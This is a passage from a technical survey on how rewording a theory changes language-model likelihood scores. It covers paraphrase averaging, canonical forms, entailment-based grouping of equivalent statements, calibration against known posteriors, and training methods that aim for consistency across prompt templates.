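With six paraphrases, Xin and colleagues' method was 23 to 83 times slower than scoring one wording. On MMLU questions processed one at a time, each question took 1.6 seconds instead of 20 milliseconds. Generating the paraphrases took 67 to 97% of the total time.

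Theories take less work to paraphrase, because a researcher can write the paraphrases once and reuse them for every dataset. But with 20 theories, ten wordings of each and five templates, every dataset needs 1,000 scoring runs instead of 20. AutoElicit avoids most of this computation because it makes its 100 requests once per prediction task and then uses an ordinary linear model for the inference. *Textual Bayes* requires a computationally intensive run of the sampler at the start, but Ross and colleagues say that each question then takes about as much computation as it does with the leading baselines.

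Reusing paraphrases no longer saves computation when a system keeps generating new hypotheses. The Metropolis–Hastings version of the Verbalized Particle Posterior, for example, proposes a rewrite of every hypothesis at each training step. Averaging over ten wordings would require a new set of paraphrases for every rewrite and about ten times as many evaluations.

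## Does rewriting every theory in a standard form remove the problem?

A researcher can use one standard wording per theory, chosen by a fixed rule, instead of averaging over many wordings. This wording, called a canonical form, replaces every other wording with the same meaning. If the rule works, two people who phrase a theory differently will score the same string, so their scores will agree exactly.

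### Three theories in one pattern

The researcher fixes one template, rewrites each theory in a controlled vocabulary and sentence pattern, merges any theories found to be equivalent, and scores each remaining theory once.

*Expressing High-Level Scientific Claims with Formal Semantics* (Bucur, Kuhn and colleagues, 2021) describes a suitable pattern, with slots for a context, a subject, a qualifier, a relation and an object. The qualifier and the relation come from closed lists. Each qualifier stands for a percentage of cases: "always" means 100%, "generally" at least 90%, "mostly" at least 50%, "frequently" at least 10% and "sometimes" at least 0.1%. The table shows three theories in this pattern.

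| Original wording | Context | Subject | Qualifier | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Losing sleep makes most people take more risks" | person | sleep deprivation | mostly | increases | risk-taking |
| "Sleep deprivation increases risk-taking in the majority of people" | person | sleep deprivation | mostly | increases | risk-taking |
| "Losing sleep makes most people more cautious" | person | sleep deprivation | mostly | decreases | risk-taking |

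The first two rows are now identical, so the researcher merges them and gives the result a single prior, which avoids counting one theory twice. If the original sentences scored −20.1, −21.7 and −21.0 nats on some data, the third theory would score lower than one wording of its rival and higher than the other. The standard form gives only two scores, say −20.6 for "increases" and −21.3 for "decreases". With equal priors, the "increases" theory then has a posterior probability of 0.67, whichever wording its author used.

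The pattern fitted 68 of 75 claims from randomly chosen scientific articles, and the other seven were too simple to need it. The vocabulary was a bigger problem, because existing vocabularies had entries for only 18 of the 128 terms in the first 50 claims. Bucur and colleagues had to define the rest.

Experts also did not reliably choose the same standard form. The paper's four authors each rewrote 25 claims independently, then compared the four versions of each claim. All four agreed on the best version for only two claims at first, and for 21 after discussion. A system that rewrites theories automatically would not include this discussion step unless someone built it in.

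### Two-way entailment

Rewriting can leave two different standard sentences that mean the same thing, so the researcher still needs a test for equivalence. The usual test comes from research on semantic entropy, which measures how unsure a model is about the meaning of its answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sample several answers to a question, group those with the same meaning and add up the probabilities in each group. If p(c) is a group's total, the semantic entropy is

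−Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over all groups c

Suppose a model asked to name the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94 nats, but the entropy over meanings is 0.33 nats because the first two answers mean the same thing and are counted together.

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two sentences belong in the same group if each entails the other. Kuhn and colleagues test this by giving a small classifier the question and both answers, which it labels as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They run it in both directions and group the answers together only if both labels are entailment. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses GPT-3.5 as the classifier.

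For short factual claims, Farquhar and colleagues loosen the rule and treat two sentences as equivalent if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This worked well for their purpose, but it would wrongly merge some theories. For example, "the coin lands heads 60% of the time" entails "the coin favors heads", but after 60 heads in 100 flips, the first theory scores about 1.4 nats higher than the second, if the second treats all rates from 50% to 100% as equally probable.

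### How often the grouping is wrong

Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 samples from each of two question sets. Their classifier was right about 93% of the time on one set and 95% on the other. When they made the model's sampling much more random, many answers became nonsensical and accuracy fell to 61%.

Later checks found more errors. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared entailment groups with a person's grouping of GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions such as "Name a continent on Earth". When the answers had several meanings, the two groupings agreed on 84 to 85% of pairs. When the person put all the answers in one group, a language model used as the classifier wrongly separated 20% of pairs, and a dedicated entailment model wrongly separated 11%. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 merged pairs and found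 that 8% had clearly been merged wrongly.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) traces many of the wrong splits to length. Entailment models gave an average similarity of 0.29 to pairs such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers and compare the lists, made the opposite error, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on one key fact.

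Rewriting the theories in a standard form should help with the first problem, because the sentences will have similar lengths, but it could make the second worse. "Sleep deprivation mostly increases risk-taking" and "sleep deprivation mostly decreases risk-taking" differ by one word, just as the contradictory answers did. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between their encodings. If the same method were used on theories written in a shared pattern, it could group opposing theories together.

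Hoche and colleagues trained their own encoder to recognize when two answers state the same fact, which improved detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 comparisons. To build the training data, they assumed that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. Theories can't be labeled this way, because many different statements about sleep and risk can be true at once.

Some splits that count as errors for answers are correct for theories. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) criticizes two-way entailment for separating two descriptions of mammals because one adds "like humans and dogs". In a theory, an added example can matter, as in "the even numbers, such as 10 and 20". Error rates measured on answers are therefore only a rough guide to error rates on theories.

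### Chains of near-paraphrases

Equivalence is transitive, so if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. A classifier's judgments are not transitive if it accepts pairs that are only nearly equivalent. The table shows four sentences, a rate that each might suggest, and the exact log-likelihood at that rate if 12 particular people out of 20 take more risks after losing sleep.

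| Who takes more risks after losing sleep? | Rate | Log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "Nearly everyone" | 90% | −19.7 |
| "The great majority of people" | 80% | −15.6 |
| "Most people" | 70% | −13.9 |
| "More than half of people" | 60% | −13.5 |

Suppose the classifier accepts each pair of neighbors and rejects all other pairs. The result then depends on the grouping rule. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting made-up answers to questions about images, puts sentences in the same group if a chain of accepted pairs connects them. It would therefore group all four sentences together, even though the first and last differ by 6.2 nats, a factor of about 500. *HEDGE* also filters out contradictions, but this wouldn't separate them, because "nearly everyone" and "more than half" don't contradict each other.

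Kuhn and colleagues' algorithm compares each new sentence only with the first member of each existing group. If it reads the table from top to bottom, it puts the first two sentences in one group and the last two in another. If it starts with "the great majority", it groups the first three sentences in the table and puts "more than half" in its own group. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order can matter, but say it caused no noticeable problem with their answers.

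Chains become more likely as groups grow. Two groups of five sentences have 25 pairs between them. If the classifier has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each pair, independently, the chance of at least one false link is 22%, and one is enough to join the groups under the chain rule. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which groups claims to measure how diverse a model's output is, adds a claim to a group if it matches any one member, then breaks up the larger groups.

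In *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, Liu (2025) treats the classifier's verdicts as noisy links in a network and looks for sets of sentences with many links among them, so a single false link has little influence. Liu proves that, under certain conditions, the error in the resulting entropy shrinks as the number of texts grows. But the proof assumes that false links appear at random with a fixed probability. The classifier may make the same mistake on every pair of phrasings that differ as "most people" and "more than half of people" do, and adding sentences would not correct it. Requiring every pair in a group to match would rule out long chains, but the researcher would still have to decide where to divide the four sentences.

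A better classifier can't settle every case, because no general procedure can always decide whether two sentences in a sufficiently rich language are logically equivalent. A sentence is valid if it is true under every interpretation of its terms, which makes it equivalent to a trivial truth such as "everything is identical to itself". A procedure that could always decide equivalence could therefore always decide validity. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists for first-order logic, which can express "all", "some", "not" and relations between things. The pattern from Bucur and colleagues translates into an even richer logic.

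Many particular equivalences are still easy to prove, and a restricted language can make testing for equivalence trivial. If every slot had to contain a term from a fixed list with no synonyms, comparing two theories would only require comparing their slots. But many theories could not be expressed in such a language.

### One wording hides the error

Rewriting every theory in a standard form removes the variation within each theory, because only one wording is left, but it doesn't make the score of that wording correct. In the sleep example, the researcher could have used "caution" as the standard term instead of "risk-taking". The first theory would then be that sleep deprivation mostly decreases caution, and the second that it mostly increases caution. If these sentences scored −21.4 and −20.9, the posterior probability of the first theory would be 0.38 instead of 0.67.

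Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for averaging, that the error in each wording's score has a standard deviation of 3 nats. If the errors of two rival theories have a correlation of c, the difference between their scores has an error with a standard deviation of

3 × √(2(1 − c))

With independent errors this is 4.2 nats, the same as for one randomly chosen wording of each theory. Averaging over ten wordings reduced it to 3.1 nats when the errors within a theory had a correlation of 0.5. A standard form matches that only if c is about 0.45, and it removes the error completely only if c is 1. The case for a standard form therefore depends on whether the shared pattern makes the errors of rival theories similar. This seems plausible for theories that differ only in "increases" versus "decreases", but less so for theories that use different terms.

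In the Number Game, an unfamiliar term can distort a theory's score. A pronic number is the product of two consecutive whole numbers, such as 3 × 4 = 12. The range from 1 to 100 contains nine pronic numbers and fifty even numbers, so each pronic number has a probability of 1/9 under "the pronic numbers" and 1/50 under "the even numbers". If the data are 12, 30 and 90, the log-likelihood of the pronic theory should be 5.1 nats higher. But if the model handles the word "pronic" poorly and gives each of these numbers a probability of 1/60, while still giving them the correct 1/50 under "the even numbers", the even theory leads by 0.5 nats. The description "products of two consecutive whole numbers" might have given the right result, but a rule that always prefers the technical name excludes it.

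A researcher who scored each theory in several wordings would have seen any large gap between the scores for its name and its description as a warning. Using only one wording hides that gap, and the intraclass correlation would be exactly 1 because the scores within each theory don't vary.

A researcher can recover some of this information by using several standard forms and applying each one to every theory. For example, one form could use technical names and another could spell out definitions. Computing a posterior under each form would show whether the choice of form matters. This requires some of the extra computation that averaging does, but it keeps the comparison between theories consistent.

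### Rewriting can change the theory

*Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications* (Kuhn, Barbano and colleagues, 2013) tested how well people rewrite scientific claims under simple rules. Each sentence had to express one thought, make sense on its own, be a complete statement and leave out uncertainty, so words such as "probably" were forbidden. Sixteen biomedical researchers turned five short texts into 163 sentences. Of these, 70% followed the rules and were accurate, 4% had only minor mistakes such as typos, and 20% broke a rule. The remaining 6% are the most worrying here because they followed every rule but misstated the original, so a format check would not catch them. Language models may make such errors more or less often than these participants, who had only just learned the rules.

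The ban on "probably" is reasonable when the word expresses an author's confidence, which belongs in the prior, but harmful when the word is part of the theory. "Someone who loses sleep will probably take more risks" allows for exceptions, while "people who lose sleep take more risks" may seem to rule them out. If dropping "probably" raises the implied rate from 80% to 99%, and 16 of 20 people who lose sleep take more risks, the theory's log-likelihood falls by 8.6 nats.

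A closed list of qualifiers can also erase a difference between theories. In the pattern from Bucur and colleagues, theories that give rates of 15% and 30% would both get the qualifier "frequently", which means at least 10%, and so would become the same sentence. Yet if 30 of 100 people show the effect, the data favor the 30% theory by 7.2 nats.

Changing a sentence from active to passive can be just as harmful. In this pattern, "Eating peanuts frequently causes severe allergic reactions" means that eating peanuts causes such a reaction at least 10% of the time, which is false. "Severe allergic reactions are frequently caused by eating peanuts" means that peanuts cause at least 10% of severe allergic reactions, which may well be true.

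To catch these errors, a researcher can ask a second model or a person who hasn't seen the original to rewrite the standard sentence in ordinary prose. An entailment classifier can then test whether this version and the original entail each other. This could reveal a missing qualifier, but it can fail if both rewriters make the same assumption or if the classifier misses the difference.

A useful second check is to compare what the original theory and the rewrite predict. The researcher writes a few possible outcomes that would distinguish likely misreadings and asks what each version implies about them. For the sleep theory, these could include one person who becomes more cautious, a group in which only a third take more risks, and a person who takes more risks without having lost sleep. Simple questions, such as whether the theory allows an outcome, work better here than hypothesis scores,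 because a difference in scores could come from a change in meaning or only from the wording. People should judge at least some of the cases, since a language model's answers may also change with the wording alone. Agreement on a few cases doesn't prove that the two versions are equivalent, but a clear disagreement is a good reason to reject the rewrite.

### When the theory becomes a formal model

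The most extreme standard form is a formal model whose likelihood can be computed directly. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) uses a language model to turn an informal description of a problem into many such models, then weights each model's predictions by how well the model explains the data. The wording of a theory can't affect the likelihood of a given formal model, but it can still affect which models the language model writes.

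That effect could be large. In one of Domke's examples, a user has recorded whether it rained on each of 22 days and wants to predict the next day. The language model wrote 1,024 models, of which 960 ran. Many put the probability of rain near 0.36 and others near 0.67, but a single model dominated the final result of 0.79. A model with a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing in each attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,024 attempts. A rewording that halved its chance per attempt would reduce this to 39%.

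Formal translation is sensitive to phrasing. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet translate paraphrased mathematical statements into formal languages. Paraphrasing affected how faithful the translations were and whether they were valid code.

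## Can calibration or training make scores independent of wording?

Averages and standard forms leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Calibration corrects those probabilities after the model produces them, and training changes the model itself.

### Subtracting a baseline

Language models give some strings a high probability whatever the question. Several corrections are meant to remove this advantage by comparing each string's probability with a baseline. Let a be a candidate answer, x an input such as a question, and t the template.

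Holtzman and colleagues proposed domain-conditional pointwise mutual information as a remedy for surface form competition. Its baseline is the answer's probability after t₀, a short lead-in with no question, such as "the answer is":

log p(a | t, x) − log p(a | t₀)

Contextual calibration keeps the template but fills it with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, describes it as a way to reduce biases such as a preference for common tokens. In its usual form, the corrected probability is

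p(a | t, x) / p(a | t, "N/A"), rescaled so that the candidates add up to 1

Batch calibration takes its baseline from the average over n unlabeled inputs:

log p(a | t, x) − log [ (1/n) Σ p(a | t, xᵢ) ]

In a hypothesis score, the scored string is the data d and the input is a wording w of the theory. The baseline then depends on the data and the template, but not on which theory the researcher is scoring. If s(w) is the hypothesis score and b(d) is the baseline,

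[s(w_A) − b(d)] − [s(w_B) − b(d)] = s(w_A) − s(w_B)

In the made-up scores for the Number Game, "the powers of two" had −5.81 and "the even numbers" had −12.94. Subtracting a baseline of −9 from both gives 3.19 and −3.94, which still differ by 7.13 nats. Subtracting log p(data) therefore can't change a posterior over theories or reduce the difference between two wordings of one theory.

The rescaling step in contextual calibration can change a posterior, because the rescaling factor differs between theories. But it doesn't bring the scores for different wordings closer together. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.6 when the theory is "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.5 under two wordings of "the coin is fair". Rescaling changes the probabilities under the two wordings to 0.5 and 0.4. This removes a general preference for heads, but the log odds under the two wordings still differ by 0.41 nats.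 As with stated probabilities, rescaling works only when the possible outcomes are few enough to list.

A baseline is useful when the theory is the string being scored. The corrected score is then

log p(w | t, d) − log p(w | t)

Suppose a model names a hidden set as "even numbers" with probability 0.06 and as "numbers divisible by two" with probability 0.01. After it has seen some data, these probabilities fall to 0.012 and 0.0025. The two wordings now differ by 1.6 nats. Subtracting each wording's log probability before the data from its log probability after gives corrected scores of −1.6 and −1.4, which removes most of the difference. If the model obeyed Bayes' rule, the corrected score would equal the log-likelihood, log p(d | t), minus log p(d), and the researcher would only have to add the theory's log prior. Imran and colleagues compared the two directions and found that real models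 don't obey the rule closely. In the ParaEval study, a correction of this kind also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Batch calibration also treats any difference between two theories' average probabilities as bias, although one theory may be right more often. Suppose theory A is right for nine datasets in ten, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 for those nine and 0.1 for the tenth. A's average is 0.82 and B's is 0.18. If the model gives A a well-founded 0.6 on the next dataset, the correction lowers it to 0.25. With a batch of one dataset, each theory's probability is divided by itself, so all theories get the same score.

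### Fitting a map to a known posterior

Dixon replaces the fixed baseline with a correction learned from cases where the correct posterior is known. The method prompts the model to choose which of a few declared states the evidence supports, so the scored string is again the theory.

The researcher first makes a semantic map, which lists the phrases that express each state. In Dixon's medical example, "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" both mean that a case is urgent. One prompt gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and a reworded prompt gives 0.20 and 0.40. The total is 0.60 both times. Phrases that match no state go into a leftover category. The researcher records the size of this category, then rescales the totals for the declared states so that they add up to one.

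These grouped probabilities are still only a measurement. To turn them into a posterior, Dixon fits a linear relation between the model's log odds and the true ones. With two states it is

model's log odds = b × true log odds + c

and the calibrated log odds are (model's log odds − c) / b. If b is 2 and c is −1, raw log odds of 3 become 2.

The same division applies to wording effects, so a paraphrase that moves the raw log odds by 1 nat moves the calibrated log odds by 1/b nats. A small b is dangerous because the model's output hardly changes with the evidence, and the correction has to magnify whatever change there is. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), a companion paper by Dixon, gives an example in which the grouped probability of an urgent case changes from 0.60 to 0.61. This moves the recovered log odds by 0.04 when b = 1 and by 0.84 when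 b = 0.05.

### The error bound

Two kinds of error can enter before this correction. The list of phrases may be wrong or incomplete, and the service may report inaccurate probabilities. Let e₁ be the total probability of the phrases that the list omits or assigns to the wrong state, e₂ the total error in the reported probabilities, and m the smallest share of probability that the declared states may cover. Dixon proves that if e₁ + e₂ is less than m, then

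sum of absolute errors in the state probabilities ≤ 2(e₁ + e₂) / m

With e₁ = 0.02, e₂ = 0.01 and m = 0.80, the bound is 0.075. If the declared states cover only 0.20 of the probability, the same errors give a bound of 0.30, because rescaling a small share magnifies its errors. The correction can magnify these errors further. In Dixon's example, where the model's log odds change by at least half as much as the true ones, the error in the recovered log odds is at most 0.30 in the first case and 1.20 in the second.

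### How well the map recovered the posterior

To test the method, Dixon created 520 scenarios about financial markets. Each had three possible states (favorable, weakening and severe stress), a prior, and five pieces of evidence such as "credit spreads remained tight". A known probability model generated the evidence, so the exact posterior was known. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini answered with the letter A, B or C. Dixon fitted the correction on 240 scenarios and tested it on 100 others.

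The errors in the table are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. The raw results are from the companion paper.

| Measure | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average divergence from the exact posterior, raw | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| Average divergence after calibration | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| Most probable state correct, raw | 65.2% | 72.0% |
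| Most probable state correct after calibration | 80.8% | 79.8% |
| Exact posterior inside the 90% uncertainty region | 94 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

Calibration removed more than three quarters of the average divergence, and the uncertainty regions contained the exact posterior about as often as they should. Calibration also made the probabilities a better guide to uncertainty. The correlation between their entropy and the entropy of the exact posterior rose from about zero to 0.74.

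The remaining error is larger than it appears from the divergences. Dixon also reports the squared error in log-ratio coordinates, which was 3.86 for GPT-4.1-mini and 3.28 for GPT-4o-mini. With three states, this equals the mean squared error in the log odds between pairs of states, so those log odds were typically off by 2.0 and 1.8 nats. Some of this error probably comes from states with tiny probabilities, where a large error in log odds barely changes the posterior. About 98% and 99% of the squared error stayed the same when Dixon repeated the measurement, so averaging over repeated calls would hardly reduce it.

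One test scenario from the companion paper shows how wrong a confident raw score can be. The prior was 0.50 for state A and 0.30 for state B. Earnings were strong, credit spreads were tight and activity was expanding, but funding conditions were only normal and volatility was elevated.

| Source | A: favorable | B: weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.941 | 0.059 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, raw | 0.026 | 0.974 |
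| GPT-4.1-mini, calibrated | 0.805 | 0.194 |
| GPT-4o-mini, raw | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| GPT-4o-mini, calibrated | 0.770 | 0.229 |

The evidence should favor A by 2.3 nats once the prior is removed, but GPT-4.1-mini's raw score favors B by 4.1 nats. Dixon attributes this to "normal" funding and "elevated" volatility matching words in the definition of B, whereas the exact calculation weighed all five pieces of evidence. If so, the error came partly from how the prompt worded the states.

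Calibration corrected this case because the models gave A too little probability throughout the benchmark. GPT-4.1-mini gave A an average probability of 0.18 in the test scenarios, when the correct average was 0.40. This kind of calibration can't recover information that the raw probabilities have lost. It uses only those probabilities, not the evidence, so two scenarios with the same raw probabilities get the same calibrated posterior even if their exact posteriors differ.

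### Printed numbers and reworded prompts

In a separate experiment, Dixon compared phrase probabilities with probabilities that the same model printed as numbers. The 200 test records were short market commentaries, with reference answers from a manual audit. Phrase probabilities matched the reference answer in 88.5% of records and printed numbers in 81.5%, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 13). Log loss was also 0.79 nats per record lower for phrase probabilities, so the printed numbers often gave high probability to wrong answers. These results measure only agreement with the reference answers, because no exact posterior existed for the commentaries.

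Dixon tested rewording on 24 of the market scenarios, running each twice, and counted how often the calibrated posterior stayed within a margin fixed in advance. After a paraphrase, it stayed within the margin in 93.8% of cases for GPT-4.1-mini and 100% for GPT-4o-mini. When the evidence came before the definitions of the states, the figures fell to 70.8% and 81.3%. With only 24 scenarios, a true failure rate of about 12% could still produce a perfect result.

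The correction itself may also partly explain the paraphrase result. In the fitted relations, the models' log odds moved at least 1.8 times as far as the true log odds, so undoing this exaggeration should shrink the effects of wording too.

A new template may need its own correction. In a simulation without a language model, Dixon added a constant prompt effect to the measured log odds, and the bias in the recovered values rose from 0.006 to 0.166. A correction estimated beforehand reduced the bias to 0.008. This works when the effect is the same in every case, but many template effects vary from case to case.

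The method has other limits for scoring theories. The market scenarios had only three states, while a list of prose theories may be long and open-ended. Each state was represented by a single letter, so the experiment didn't test the grouping of synonyms, and repeated measurements can't reveal a mistake in the list of phrases. Both models are small and old by current standards. Calibration also requires cases with a known posterior, but a researcher who already has a probability model for the theories of interest doesn't need a language model to score them. Researchers might instead calibrate on artificial cases and apply the correction to real ones. This need not take many cases, since thirty calibration scenarios reduced the error for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.045. However, Dixon cautions that the correction is valid only for the kinds of evidence, prompts and states on which it was tested.

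### Training on theories with known likelihoods

Known distributions can also serve as training data. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, asked models for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. This task is close to scoring a hypothesis when the correct score is known, because the prompt states how the number is generated and the true likelihood of every number is known.

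The "soft-target" method computes the correct probability of each next token. Suppose the only possible numbers are 12, 17 and 23, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is one token. The first digit should be 1 or 2 with equal probability. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.4 and 7 with probability 0.6. Training minimizes the divergence KL(correct‖model) at each position. A "hard-target" method instead trains on numbers sampled from the distribution, which gives less information per example and took about ten times as many training steps.

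Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 other families. The typical distance between the models' samples and the correct distribution fell by a factor of two to four, and the divergence per token fell roughly tenfold. The drop in divergence matters more for likelihoods, because the same kind of divergence measures how many nats a true theory loses on average when the model's predictions are wrong.

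The gains held when the team reworded the prompt in four ways. The trained models did better under their worst rewording than the untrained model did under its best, so the improvement isn't tied to one template. The trained models may still give different scores under different wordings, since the comparison measures only the size of the errors.

Training made some models worse, mainly at arithmetic. The larger obstacle is that most prose theories don't come with exact probabilities, so a researcher would have to train on numerical examples and rely on the effect carrying over to prose. The trained models did give more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, but there was no correct distribution to compare those answers with.

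### Training on many phrasings

Other methods train for consistency across phrasings and don't need a known probability for any answer. Sadrieh compared several of them on four models from the Llama and Qwen families, using 48 datasets for training and 11 for testing. Each dataset had several templates written by people. The models wrote out their answers, and each answer was scored from 0 to 1 on its overlap with the reference.

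Sadrieh first asked whether some templates are simply worse than others. The analysis compares two gaps:

interaction fraction = 1 − (gap between the best and worst templates' averages) / (average gap between the best and worst templates on a single question)

If the same template is best on every question and another is always worst, the fraction is 0. If one template works only on question 1 and another only on question 2, both average 50%, so the first gap is 0 and the fraction is 1.

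The fraction averaged 54% and exceeded 70% on two kinds of test, one on logical inference and one on word meanings. It is a ratio of best-to-worst gaps, not a share of variance in the statistical sense, although Sadrieh describes it as the share of the variability in a question's results that comes from the interaction between template and question. Answers that flip for no systematic reason also raise it. Still, it suggests that much of the problem would remain even with a better template for the whole dataset. For theories, the corresponding interaction is the part of a template effect that can change the posterior.

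The simplest training method shows the model each question in many templates. It usually raised accuracy more than the other methods, but it improved consistency much more on familiar tasks and templates than on new ones. For Llama 3.2 1B, training on about five templates per dataset instead of one lowered the variance of a question's score by roughly 60% on new questions from the training datasets, but by only about 23% on new tasks with new templates.

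A consistency loss adds a penalty when the model's predictions differ between templates. In the version that Sadrieh tested, the total loss is

usual training loss + λ × average JS(p_t, p_t′), over all pairs of templates for the same question

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, p_t is the model's average prediction for the answer tokens under template t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

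Contrastive alignment works on hidden states instead of predictions. It rewards the model if a question's hidden state h is closer to its state h⁺ under another template than to the states h⁻ of other questions:

−log { exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / [exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ)] }

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to small differences in similarity. When τ is 0.05, similarities of 0.90 for the same question and 0.80 and 0.70 for two other questions give a loss of 0.14. If all three similarities are equal, the loss rises to 1.10.

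### When the templates pull in different directions

Sadrieh's own methods address the conflicts between gradients that can arise when a model is trained on many templates. Each template produces a gradient, which specifies how to change every parameter, and ordinary training averages these gradients. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs for 57% of the parameters. The averaged gradient was about 20% shorter than the mean length of the individual gradients.

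At least two of the five templates disagreed on the direction of change for 57% of the parameters, well below the 94% expected if the directions were random. The gradients were fairly similar overall, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54. Some cancellation may be useful, because averaging removes changes that help with only one phrasing.

Prompt-TIES removes the smallest 20% of the entries in each gradient. For each parameter, it then finds whether the positive or negative values have the larger total and averages only those values. If three templates give +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average is 1.3 and the merged value is 2.5. Prompt-DARE instead drops 20% of the entries at random, enlarges the rest to compensate, and merges them in the same way.

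The table shows the variance of a question's score across templates on the new tasks. It covers only questions that the model answered acceptably under at least one template. When each score is either 0 or 1, the variance can't exceed 0.25.

| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 0.149 | 0.133 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Many templates, shuffled | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
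| All of a question's templates in one batch | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Consistency loss | 0.124 | 0.143 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| Contrastive alignment | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Prompt-DARE | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.033 |

Gradient merging nearly halved the variance in the two small models. Compared with shuffled training, Prompt-TIES lowered the average score by about 2 points in Llama 3.2 1B and by less than 1 in Qwen3 0.6B. In the 8B models, where Sadrieh trained small added matrices instead of all the parameters, merging had no clear advantage over the best alternatives.

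These figures come from written answers. When Sadrieh also ranked the answer options by log-likelihood, which is closer to a hypothesis score, the benefit almost disappeared. Compared with ordinary averaging of the same batches, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance by 11% in Llama 3.2 1B and by 2% in Qwen3 0.6B, but raised it by 4% in Llama 3.1 8B. Training that makes a model write the same answer under every template may therefore do little to make the probabilities that Bayesian inference needs more consistent.

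### Consistency that did not transfer

On held-out questions from the training datasets, the consistency loss gave Llama 3.2 1B the lowest divergence between templates of any method, 0.024 compared with 0.032 for shuffled training. On new tasks, its divergence was 0.088, slightly higher than the 0.084 for shuffled training. A researcher who trained a model on paraphrased theories about coins could likewise get stable scores for theories about coins but unstable scores for theories about sleep.

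Contrastive alignment failed for a different reason. Sadrieh measured how much closer the hidden states for different wordings of a question were to one another than to those for other questions. In Llama 3.2 1B, the difference was 0.78 at the last token of the answer but only 0.21 at the last token of the prompt, no better than with shuffled training. The model had learned to group texts that already included the correct answer.

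Moving the loss to the end of the prompt raised the difference there to 0.61. But the variance of the scores stayed the same or rose slightly, and the average score of Qwen3 0.6B fell by 4.4 points. Methods with more similar hidden states tended to perform better, but making the hidden states similar didn't improve performance.

### A score must still respond to the evidence

A useless model that gives every theory the same score would incur no consistency penalty, and only the usual training loss rules it out.

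Low variance can be misleading even when the model's answers still change with the template. Suppose a model answers a question correctly under four of seven templates. The variance of its score is 4/7 × 3/7 = 0.24. If, after training, the model is correct under only one template, the variance falls to 0.12, although the model has become worse. Sadrieh excludes questions that the model never answers acceptably, but this question would still count. Sadrieh also looked at six questions on which shuffled training had produced very inconsistent answers. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but for one of those four, the answer was wrong.

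Dixon also tested whether the scores respond to changes in evidence. Leaving out evidence raised the divergence from the exact posterior by 0.17 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini. Replacing one piece of evidence with a contradictory one moved the calibrated posterior in the right direction in 96% and 100% of runs, while adding an irrelevant sentence moved it only slightly. The contradiction and irrelevant-sentence tests used 12 scenarios per model. A move in the right direction can still be far too large or too small.

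Less reassuringly, Dixon also found that removing the prior or the detailed definitions of the states had no clear average effect on the error. The definitions are the closest thing in that experiment to a theory's wording, and a score that depends on what a theory claims should usually get worse without them. The study may have been too small to detect the change, or the rest of the prompt may have given the models enough information.

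For theories, a researcher can use data with known likelihoods to measure both how strongly scores respond to evidence and how much they vary with wording. The response to evidence is the slope of the difference between two theories' scores plotted against the true log Bayes factor for many datasets, and it should be 1. The wording effect is the standard deviation of that difference across wordings, in nats, divided by the slope. Suppose model A has a slope of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 nat, and model B has a slope of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The wording effect is then 1 nat for A and 1.25 nats for B, so B is worse even though its standard deviation is half of A's.

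The test also needs rewordings that change the meaning. A model trained to ignore small changes of phrasing might give similar scores to "sleep deprivation increases risk-taking" and "sleep deprivation decreases risk-taking". When the data favor one of these theories, their scores should differ by as much as their true likelihoods do.
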